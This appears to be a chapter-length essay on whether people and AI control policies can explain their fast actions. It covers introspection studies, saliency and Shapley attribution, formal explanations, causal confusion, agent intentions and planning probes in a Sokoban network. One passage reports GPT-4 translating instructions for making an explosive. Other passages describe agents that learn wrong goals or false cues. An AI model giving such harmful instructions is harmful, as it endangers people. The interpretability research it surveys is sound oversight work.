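*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can explain their choices. Its five studies included 1,144 people. Of these, 421 were observers, and the rest each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described every option by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of its kitchen.

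A simple model of such a choice gives each option a value

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

where each *x* is the option's score on one attribute and each *w* is the weight that the person gives to that attribute. The person picks the option with the higher value. The researchers worked out the weights that best fitted each person's choices and compared them with the weights that the person reported. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists who read a description of the studies of homes had predicted 0.44.

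Morris and colleagues think that earlier researchers underestimated people's accuracy by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes in this way. Only 40% of the participants did. The others took shortcuts, such as deciding based on a single attribute, and the new analysis allowed for this.

People might score well just by knowing what most people want in a home, so the researchers showed each observer all the choices that one decider had made and paid the observers for accuracy. The deciders' average correlations were still higher, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is a much harder test than Nisbett and Bellows used, because these observers had seen the actual choices. The result is good but not conclusive evidence of privileged access, because the deciders might have relied on memories of similar past choices.

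These results don't carry over directly to reflexes. The table named every attribute, so people only had to say how much each one had mattered, whereas a ball catcher would have to pick out the angle of gaze from everything he sees and feels. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that influences may be harder to notice when nobody lists the attributes. Participants also had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing.

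Even under these favourable conditions, the participants had more trouble reporting how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, if any. That is well above the 17% expected from guessing, but most people still got part of the answer wrong.

### Can a false explanation be useful?

In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that people can gain useful information by making up reasons for what they have done. Much of our behaviour comes from habits, instincts and social norms. These do not work by weighing beliefs and desires, but learning, evolution and culture have shaped them, so the actions they produce are often sensible. Cushman argues that when people rationalize such an action, they work out which beliefs and desires would have made it reasonable and then adopt them, which lets them use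 information from their habits and instincts in later reasoning.

Suppose a driver always slows down at a certain bend because of near misses she has long forgotten. When asked why, she says the bend is dangerous. She didn't consult that belief when she slowed down, so her answer is false as an account of what went on in her mind. But the bend is dangerous, and now that she has put this into words, she can warn her son about it or take another road in icy weather. Cushman calls this kind of explanation a useful fiction.

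Several commentators disagreed with Cushman about what rationalization is for. Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel replied that inventing reasons for a past action is not the central case of rationalization, and that his account obscures the harm rationalizing does. Jake Quilty-Dunn argued that people change their attitudes to fit what they have done mostly to protect their image of themselves as competent and moral, not to extract information. P. Kyle Stanford, Ashley Thomas and Barbara Sarnecka suggested that rationalizing mainly makes people more predictable, and so more attractive to cooperate with. They added that it can sometimes improve decisions by making beliefs less accurate.

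How useful the fiction is depends on where the action came from. A habit formed through near misses contains information about the road, but a tendency to pick whatever is on the right contains none about stockings, so a shopper who comes to believe that the rightmost pair is brighter has only gained a false belief. Bortolotti regards such beliefs as a serious drawback of confabulation, although she also thinks that explaining themselves helps people feel competent and coherent, which can make them better at pursuing their goals. Neither benefit makes the explanation faithful, and Cushman himself accepts that it misdescribes the process behind the action.

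### When people are right about themselves

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about their reasons quite often. They thought people report a cause accurately if they noticed it and still remember it, if it is a plausible cause of what they did, and if few other plausible causes could mislead them. For example, someone who has just been hit by a stranger will know why he dislikes the stranger. The longer people wait to explain themselves, the more they forget, and the more their explanations will resemble the ones anyone else would give.

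People also explain their judgments more accurately when they have learned explicit rules for making them. Nisbett and Wilson expect a car mechanic to be reasonably accurate about how he tells ignition trouble from carburettor trouble, because he has learned what to look for. But he could give the same explanation before he opened the bonnet, so its accuracy is not evidence that he observed his own thinking.

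The later experiments also suggest that people are more likely to report a choice correctly when they had a clear and steady preference, and that they can say a good deal about their reasons when someone has listed the possible considerations and they have had time to attend to how they choose. Fast actions rarely meet these last two conditions. Even then, people can usually report what they were trying to do and what they were paying attention to, which Nisbett and Wilson distinguish from the process that produced the action.

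The driver who swerved round the cyclist is therefore in a fairly good position to say why. A cyclist falling into her lane is hard to miss and an obvious reason to swerve, so "to avoid the cyclist" is probably true, provided there wasn't also a pothole there that could have made her swerve. Her passenger could have given the same answer, though, so it doesn't show that she has special insight into herself. If we asked what first alerted her, or how she judged there was room in the next lane, she would be more like the ball catchers, and her confidence would be little evidence that she was right.

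## What can attribution methods show about a control policy?

Engineers can give a frozen policy network the same camera frame as often as they like, change one part of it and see whether the action changes. Attribution methods use this to score each input by how much it contributed to the action. Nobody can run the same test on a person catching a ball, because he cannot repeat exactly the same catch with one of the things he sees missing. He also cannot say which of those things guide his running.

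But "contributed" can mean several things, and the braking controller shows how different they are. It brakes if the camera, the radar or both report an obstacle, and on this occasion both did. If we write 1 for a report and 0 for no report, its output is

*f*(*c*, *r*) = *c* + *r* − *cr*

where *c* is the camera, *r* is the radar, and an output of 1 means braking.

### Gradients

The cheapest scores come from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. If a policy π gives action *a* the probability π(*a* | *o*) after observation *o*, the score of input *i* is

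*G*ᵢ = |∂π(*a* | *o*) / ∂*o*ᵢ|

One backward pass through the network gives every input's score. When the inputs are pixels, researchers display the scores as a heat map over the image, called a saliency map.

In our controller, the gradient for the camera is 1 − *r*, which is 0 because the radar is reporting an obstacle. The gradient for the radar is also 0 because the camera is reporting one too. A slightly weaker signal from one sensor would make no difference while the other is at full strength. A learned network that gives its action a probability close to 1 can have tiny gradients too, even if the action depends entirely on the camera input.

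### Removing part of the input

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, thought that gradient maps of game-playing agents were generally poor and proposed making a larger change. They blur one small region of the image and compare the policy's outputs before and after:

*S*ᵢ = ½ ‖π(*o*) − π(*o*′ᵢ)‖²

Here *o*′ᵢ is the image with region *i* blurred, and the double bars mean that we square the change in each action's output and add up the squares.

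This score can be high for a region that has nothing to do with the chosen action. Suppose a policy gives braking a probability of 80%, turning left 5% and turning right 15%. If blurring a side road swaps the figures for left and right, the score goes up, although the policy is as likely to brake as before. Puri and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, correct for this by combining two quantities. One is Δ*p*, the drop in the probability of the chosen action. The other is *K* = 1/(1 + *D*), where *D* measures how much the relative probabilities of the other actions have changed. The score is

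*S*ᵢ = 2*K*Δ*p* / (*K* + Δ*p*)

which is high only if both are high. In the example Δ*p* is 0, so the side road gets a score of 0.

Neither version helps with our controller. If we remove either the camera's report or the radar's, the other still makes the car brake, so both reports score 0. The car would have driven on if we had removed both, so a reader who concluded from the scores that neither sensor mattered would be wrong. We could remove inputs in pairs, but an image with 1,000 regions has 499,500 pairs, and if the policy uses three regions that can each replace the others, removing any two still won't change its decision.

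### Dividing the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Imagine that all the inputs start at a baseline, such as "no detection", and then switch to their actual values one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in output when it switches, averaged over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ ( |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ) × ( *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) )

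The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *n* is the number of inputs. The term *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* have their actual values, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

The camera and radar in our controller can switch in only two orders. Whichever switches first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each sensor's average contribution is therefore 0.5, and the two scores add up to the whole difference between braking and not braking.

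A related method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradient along a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

At a fraction α of the way along, the gradient for each of our sensors is 1 − α, which also integrates to 0.5.

Both methods depend on the baseline. If we had compared the situation with a road where the radar always detects something, perhaps because of a metal bridge, the car would have braked at the baseline too, and both sensors would score 0. Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since 20 inputs already have more than a million subsets. Researchers therefore usually estimate them, which is the subject of *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead computes bounds that provably contain the exact values.

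### Four true answers

We could also ask which inputs guarantee the action. A set of inputs is a sufficient reason if the policy would choose the same action whatever the other inputs were. In our controller, the camera's report and the radar's report are each a sufficient reason for braking, so we would have to remove both to stop the braking.

| Question about the braking | Answer |
|---|---|
| Would removing one report have stopped it? | No, for either sensor (0 and 0) |
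| How do we divide the difference from a road with no detections? | Equally (0.5 and 0.5) |
| Which report guarantees it by itself? | Either one |
| What is the least we must remove to stop it? | Both reports |

All four answers are true, but none shows what the braking was for. An engineer who wants to know whether the car can cope with a broken radar needs the first answer. She would be wrong to read the radar's 0.5 as the amount of braking that would be lost if the radar failed.

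Tests of faithfulness disagree for the same reason. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common ones. A sufficiency test keeps only the inputs in the explanation and measures how far the output falls, while a comprehensiveness test removes those inputs instead. Suppose the explanation is "the camera". The car still brakes if we keep only the camera's report, which is a perfect result for sufficiency, but it also brakes if we remove that report, which is the worst possible result for comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so a claim that a method is "more faithful" means little unless we know which test was used.

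Redundancy causes a further problem when the controller is learned. In the training data the camera and radar almost always agree, so one network may rely mainly on the camera while another, trained in the same way, relies mainly on the radar and drives just as well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated like this, no ranking of them can be faithful to each network, the same for all equally good networks, and complete, meaning that it always puts one input ahead of the other. A faithful ranking must put the camera first for one network and the radar first for the other, so it can't be the same for both. An engineer can still find out which sensor her own network relies on, but the answer may change when the network is retrained.

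### Testing saliency maps in Atari games

Many researchers have used saliency maps more loosely. They watch an agent play a video game with the heat map laid over the screen, then describe its strategy. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. It is hard to see how anyone could test some of the others, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

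Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to represent a certain thing, and this results in a certain behaviour. The claim then predicts what should happen when the objects move. They tested such predictions in ToyBox, a version of the Atari games in which researchers can move bricks or enemies and get a normal picture of the new situation. Blurring part of the screen, by contrast, creates a picture that the game would never produce, and a network's response to it may not mean much.

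Their first test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The agent's saliency map was bright over a tunnel through the bricks, and a popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If so, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when they shifted the bricks left and brightened when they shifted them right. Mirroring the screen also changed the pattern. The agent therefore doesn't seem to have learned about tunnels in general. The test can't rule out that it learned to aim at tunnels in one part of the wall, because the researchers measured how bright the tunnel was on the map, not where the agent sent the ball.

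Their second test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers reset the score every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four treatments changed the agent's reward, typically because it died early, so the agent did depend on the score. But the score's brightness followed almost the same pattern over time as before, and changes in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The map correctly identified a surprising input but gave almost no indication of how much the agent's success depended on it.

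The third claim was that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached. The researchers measured this over 1,000 frames and found correlations between distance and brightness of −0.30 to 0.12 for the five enemies. When they repositioned the enemies, every correlation was within 0.07 of zero. The pattern behind the claim was barely present. Like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings, the people watching the agent had supplied a cause that made sense to them.

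Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool", not an explanatory one. The maps can suggest what to test but don't replace the test. The study covered only two games and one training method, so we can't infer from it what share of the other published claims is false.

### Recent work on policies

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) follow this advice in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up saliency over whole objects, such as the ball or the paddle, across a fixed set of inputs. They track these totals during training, compare them with how the agent behaves when conditions change, and repeat the analysis with other saliency methods. In one case study, they diagnosed overfitting to redundant senses in a simulated human body that could both see and feel its own position.

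Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) object in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* that blurring one region at a time misses the joint effect of several. They train a second network, VisionMask, to draw the maps. A map scores well in training if the policy still chooses the same action when given only the highlighted part, and favours no action when given only the rest. In our controller, highlighting the camera alone would meet the first requirement but not the second, because the radar would still make the car brake. Training would therefore push the map towards highlighting both sensors. VisionMask scored as more faithful than five earlier methods across six environments, including a driving simulator. This is encouraging, although the tests added and deleted highlighted pixels, which is close to what VisionMask was trained on.

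*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) studies a different kind of policy, which plans delivery routes by choosing the next stop. Changing the stop with the highest attribution score altered the decision about half the time (47–52%). Networks with random weights changed their decisions much less often, so the scores reflect something the policy has learned. However, three attribution methods did almost equally well on this test while highlighting different types of information. A dispatcher who asked why the van went to a certain street could get three different explanations, and she could not use this test to choose between them.

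### Learning to brake from the brake light

Attribution can be most useful when a policy has learned the wrong thing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan and colleagues, gives the example of a policy that learns to drive from videos that show the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the human driver brakes, so the policy can learn to brake when it sees the light. At 20 frames per second, three seconds of braking fill 60 frames, and the light might be on in all but the first. A policy that braked only when the light was on would get 59 of these 60 frames right. But when that policy is driving, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so it never starts to brake.

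Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe this as a general pattern in which a causally confused policy makes few errors on recorded data but performs badly when it is in control. *GABRIL* (2025) still calls causal confusion a common problem.

A faithful saliency map of the confused driving policy would highlight the dashboard. This would tell the engineers something important, because no passenger would guess that the car braked in response to its own brake light, and the policy's low error on recorded drives would not reveal it. But a false cue isn't always confined to one part of the image. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the copycat problem, in which a policy uses its previous action as the cue. The policy can often infer that action from how the scene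 moves between frames. A saliency map of such a policy might highlight the road and the car ahead, just as it would for a policy that was braking for a good reason, because the map shows where the policy got its information but not what it inferred from it.

Researchers have tried several ways to prevent causal confusion. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), de Haan and colleagues first train policies for many different assumptions about which inputs caused the expert's actions, then intervene to find out which assumption is correct. The number of possible assumptions doubles with every input, and they tested their solution only in simplified settings. Pfrommer and colleagues vary the starting state of the system to identify inputs that did not influence the expert, and *GABRIL* uses recordings of where people looked. Gaze is useful here because the ball catchers could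 look in the right places without being able to say what they were doing.

### What the scores cannot tell us

Suppose we add a strict braking controller, which brakes only if both sensors report an obstacle, and a gentle one, which brakes at half strength for each report. When both sensors report an obstacle, all three controllers brake fully and give the camera and radar Shapley values of 0.5 each. If the camera then fails, our controller still brakes fully, the gentle one brakes at half strength and the strict one does not brake at all. The Shapley values can't be used to predict these differences.

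*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output at the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score its own function would get alone.

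The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The input in question can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough. For any behaviour within that range, it must include models that behave this way there and follow simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

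Now suppose a user wants to tell two local behaviours apart, such as whether the output rises or falls when the input increases slightly. Whatever rule she uses to decide this from the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is how often the rule is right when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity is how often it is right when the second is. Each is calculated for the worst case among the possible models. Tossing a coin without looking at the model scores 0.5 on both, and the rule is not guaranteed to do better.

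The reason is easy to see with only one input. Suppose a policy chooses a braking force based on the distance to an obstacle. The force is 0.6 at 20 metres and 0 at the baseline of 100 metres. Completeness requires the distance to have a score of 0.6, whether the force would rise or fall if the obstacle were slightly closer. The general proof similarly changes the model's function outside the range of interest to give the score any chosen value.

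This is a worst-case result, and attribution methods might work better on ordinarily trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the methods could tell if increasing an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but were no better than guessing on images. None of these networks was a control policy, but driving policies also take images as input, so the methods may fail on them too.

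The theorem doesn't make Shapley values wrong as a way of dividing credit, and it doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as blurring a region. The gradient is still reliable for small enough changes. Most importantly, engineers can answer a precise question by running the model many times. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of testing whether a 5% change in ten inputs can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs will detect such a change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. At openpilot's rate of 20 frames per second, that would take about 17 minutes. But the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so nobody could check a whole camera image this way.

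### Proving that some inputs are enough

Even 20,000 runs may miss the one case in which the action changes. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, use proofs instead. If the policy *N* chose action *a* when its inputs had the values *v*, a set of inputs *E* is a sufficient reason when

for every *x*: if *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *E*, then *N*(*x*) = *a*

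A program called a verifier searches for an input that agrees with *v* on *E* but leads to a different action. If it proves that none exists, the explanation is correct by definition. To find a small explanation, one can start with all the input features and try dropping them one at a time, keeping only those necessary for the guarantee.

In our controller, if we try dropping the camera first, we end up with the radar as the explanation, and vice versa. One engineer could therefore prove that the radar's report was enough, and another that the camera's was, but neither proof would show that the other sensor played no part.

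Bassan and colleagues explain whole sequences of actions, because what a policy does now affects what it observes next. They tested two kinds of policy trained by reinforcement learning. One moved around a grid using 8 inputs and had two layers of 8 neurons. The other steered a robot called TurtleBot using 9 inputs, mostly distance readings, and had two layers of 32 neurons. Knowing how one step leads to the next makes the explanations much shorter, since an input fixed at one step may determine others later. In one eight-step run on the grid, fixing five values was enough to force the entire path. These were some of the agent's location readings at the start and one sensor reading at the sixth step.

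The paper's best method for finding the smallest possible explanation took an average of 39 seconds for the grid and 267 seconds for the robot, and finished in at least 96% of cases. When SHAP and LIME, another popular method, were used to choose the same number of inputs, those inputs often failed to guarantee the actions, and failed more often for longer sequences. The comparison is a little unfair to SHAP, which divides credit among inputs and isn't designed to find a sufficient set. But it is a good reason not to read the top few SHAP scores as "the reasons" for an action.

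The robot's network would have roughly 1,500 weights, compared with 10 million parameters in the motor-command network of Figure's humanoid. Verification time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, report that the strictest kind of explanation is hard to compute for networks with more than tens of nonlinear units. They handle networks with hundreds of thousands of units by letting the verifier leave some inputs undecided. Their explanations sort the inputs into those that provably don't matter, those for which the verifier found a change that alters the output, and those it could not decide. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) saves time by starting with a much smaller, simplified network and refining it only as needed.

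In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) reduced the explanation time for one traffic-sign recognition network from 185 seconds to about 7, and the explanations were slightly smaller on average. They also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, trained on small colour photographs.

These larger networks classify images and do not control anything. Their guarantees are also weaker than the ones for the grid and the robot, where the inputs outside the explanation could take any possible value. In the traffic-sign experiments, each pixel could change by only 0.01, or about 1% of its range. Removing a pedestrian from a camera frame changes many pixels by far more. Even with such a proof for a driving policy, a passenger would not know whether the car would have stopped without the pedestrian. To find out, engineers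 would have to edit the pedestrian out and run the policy again.

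## Can we recover what a fast action was meant to achieve?

If engineers edit the pedestrian out of the video, run the policy again, and find that the car no longer brakes, they know that the pedestrian mattered but not what the braking was for. The policy may have braked to avoid hitting him, or it may have had no such aim and copied human drivers, who tend to brake near pedestrians.

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) cite an estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to what someone intended. They ask whether anyone can still recover, after training, the future that an agent expected its action to bring about.

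### Two routes to the same reward

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning store an action value *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is the total reward they can expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and then following their policy:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …]

Here *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent takes whichever action has the highest value. This is fast because it only compares a few numbers. But we can't tell from an action's value which future the reward was supposed to come from.

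Yau and colleagues describe an agent that makes two moves, each of them up or down. The first move earns nothing, and the second earns 2 if it repeats the first and 1 if it doesn't. The best sequences are up-up and down-down. Without discounting (γ = 1), both first moves have a value of 2, so someone who knows only that the starting position is worth 2 can't tell which sequence the agent expects to follow.

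From this example they derive a theorem that if a problem has more than one optimal policy, nobody can produce an explanation of this kind after training, because the values are ambiguous. The example supports a narrower claim, that we can't read the expected future from a single value. Suppose we see the agent go up, we know where each move leads, and we can read the rest of its values. Going up again is worth 2 and going down is worth 1, so we can predict that it will go up. We could also run the policy and watch. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out every explanation worked out after training.

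*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to infer an agent's aims only from watching it, without the reward function or access to the network. The method records how often the agent takes each action in each type of situation and what happens next. An observer then proposes aims the agent might have, such as delivering soup, and the method calculates how strongly the agent's behaviour suggests each one at any moment. The observer can only test aims she has thought of, so if the behaviour fits none of them, she has to think of more.

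### Keeping a record during training

Watching an agent shows where its policy leads, but this may differ from the future that shaped its values, for instance if the world has changed since training or the agent learned from unrepresentative examples. Yau and colleagues therefore keep a record while the agent learns. For each state and action, their "belief map" **H** contains the expected number of future visits to each state-action pair, with later visits discounted by γ.

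The standard rule for learning *Q* moves the old value a fraction α of the way towards a new estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α(*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*))

where *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is the action with the highest value there. The belief map follows the same rule, except that a marker replaces the reward:

**H**(*s*, *a*) ← **H**(*s*, *a*) + α(**1** + γ**H**(*s*′, *a*′) − **H**(*s*, *a*))

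The marker **1** is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. If we multiply each entry in **H** by the reward for that state and action and add up the results, the second rule turns into the first. So if *Q* and **H** both start at zero, they agree after every update:

**H**(*s*, *a*) · **R** = *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where **R** lists the rewards. In the two-move example, the map for going up has a 1 for the first move up and a 1 for the second, which gives 1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. The map for going down also gives 2, but its entries are in different places, so we can now tell the two futures apart.

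Yau and colleagues tested this on a simplified game of blackjack, in which a player draws cards to get as close as possible to 21 without going over. When the player's cards add up to 10 and the dealer shows a 7, the belief map for drawing a card shows that the agent expects to keep drawing until it has a high total, with a peak at 20 because so many cards count as 10. They also trained a weaker agent on a small, fixed set of past games. Its play shows that it stops drawing too early, and the belief map shows that it does so because its values reflect an exaggerated chance of going over 21.

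The guarantee holds only if the agent keeps its values in a table that starts at zero. A neural network starts with random weights, so its belief map is an approximation. The method also works best for small problems, because the map needs an entry for every state and action. A camera can produce far too many images to list. A policy trained purely by imitation, such as openpilot's, has no action values to break down.

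A belief map also doesn't describe anything the agent consults when it acts. The blackjack agent chooses by comparing values and would play the same way if someone deleted the map. The map is like a diary kept by the driver who slows down at a bend because of near misses she has forgotten. The diary can truthfully explain how she acquired the habit, but it doesn't show that she thought about an accident today. Ashton and Franklin similarly suggest that we may be able to call such agents intentional only if we consider them together with their training environment.

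### What counts as an intended outcome?

So far, we have asked which outcomes an agent expected, but people don't intend every outcome they expect. A driver who brakes hard may know that her coffee will spill without intending to spill it. Intention has no agreed formal definition, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a well-known textbook calls the attempt to give one "the road to hell".

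Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition that we can apply to machines. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would have made the other action just as good for the agent. If *U* is how good an action is for the agent on average, the condition for action *a* and outcome *o* is that, for some alternative *a*′,

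*U*(*a*) ≤ *U*(*a*′ with *o* guaranteed)

One of their examples is a surgical robot whose patient has a brain tumour. The patient will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. The robot operates, and the patient dies. Did the robot intend the patient's death?

Suppose survival is worth 1 to the robot, death is worth 0, and surgery succeeds 10% of the time. Operating is then worth 0.1 and withholding surgery is worth 0. If we guarantee that the patient also dies without surgery, withholding it is still worth 0, which is less than the 0.1 for operating. So the robot did not intend the death, although the operation caused it. If the surgery had succeeded, the robot would have intended the patient's survival. Guaranteeing that he survives without surgery makes withholding it worth 1, or 0.1 if the guarantee covers only the cases in which surgery would have worked. Both values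 are at least as high as the 0.1 for operating.

Suppose a driving policy brakes for a pedestrian. Driving on would hit him and scores −100, while braking scores −1 because of the delay. If we guarantee that he will be unharmed even if the car drives on, driving on scores 0, which is better than braking, so keeping him safe was an intended outcome. Braking also spilled the passenger's coffee. If we instead guarantee that the coffee spills either way, driving on still scores −100 or worse, so the spill was a side effect.

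Suppose there is also a red light, with a penalty of 50 for running it. Guaranteeing the pedestrian's safety is no longer enough, because driving on is still worth −50. We also have to guarantee that the car doesn't run the light. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good. Both outcomes belong to that set, so the policy intended both, while the coffee is still a side effect.

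### Testing for intentions

Nobody can look up these numbers in a real driving policy. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version of the definition, which tests whether the agent changes its action when the outcome is guaranteed in advance. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best action, however we change its environment, and switches to another action only when it is strictly better.

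They apply this test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so it was not going there only to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it. On an ordinary level, both agents run right and collect the coin, so the difference in their aims is visible only under the intervention.

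We could test the driving policy by putting the pedestrian behind a strong glass barrier. If the car drives past, this is some evidence that it had been braking to keep him safe. But if it still brakes, the reason may be that the policy has never encountered such a barrier and so doesn't represent him as safe behind it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their test requires the observer and the agent to have the same causal model.

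The test can also be too easy to pass. Suppose we put the pedestrian on a footbridge and the car drives under it. A policy that brakes for any human shape at road level would pass, even if nothing in the network corresponds to harm. Ward and colleagues say that under their behavioural definition, any system that adapts its behaviour may count as having intentions, and that the definition is more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble rational agents. We would have better grounds for talking about a policy's purpose if it responded correctly to barriers, footbridges and cardboard figures than if it passed a single test.

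Sometimes an intervention changes more than we meant it to. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. The added sentence may have revealed what the instructions were for, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. Either may be a better explanation than the naive reading of the test, which is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive.

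These problems arise because the same action can come from different goals combined with different models of the world, so we have to assume something about the agent's model to infer its goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, and that others can extract this model from its policy. This result supports using the test on very versatile agents, but it has little bearing on a policy that has only learned to follow a lane and brake.

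Researchers can also try to measure an agent's beliefs separately. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a language model that has to fetch a key and unlock a door in a small maze. Probes estimate what the model represents about its situation, and its choices reveal which situations it values. Researchers can then tell whether a bad move came from a mistaken belief or went against what the model represented.

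### Planning inside the network

A policy that produces no written reasoning might still plan internally. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

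The network learned by trial and error, without a built-in world model or planning procedure. Its three layers run three times before each move, and its internal state carries over to the next move. It never writes out reasoning, so its moves are fast decisions.

Bush and colleagues say that an agent is planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They first trained probes to predict, from the network's activity at each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They scored the probes from 0 to 1, where 1 means a probe finds every such event and predicts none that don't happen. For box pushes, probes on the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction. Probes given only the board,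 including the neighbouring squares, scored at most 0.42. The network had therefore computed something about its future moves that was not easy to read off the board.

When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route was blocked. This is the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but it is weaker than the other evidence because it depends on people interpreting examples.

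To test whether the plans affected the moves, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then changed the network's internal activity so that it represented the player as never stepping onto the short route and as starting on the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the network solved the level by the long route 90–99% of the time, compared with 28–34% when they added random patterns of similar size. Similar changes to the planned route of a box worked 56–81% of the time, compared with 4–32% for random patterns.

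The researchers also made the player stand still for the first five moves, which gave the network 15 more runs through its layers. During this time, the plan that the probes read out became a better prediction of what the player went on to do. The network also solved more levels with the extra time, and it acquired this ability at about the same stage of training as it began to form plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that extra time helps more on levels with longer solutions, as we would expect if the network used it to plan.

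### How the Sokoban network chooses a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a similar network and found that they could read its plans without probes. The network stores its state in 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high number on a square usually means that the player or a box will later move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier moves cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

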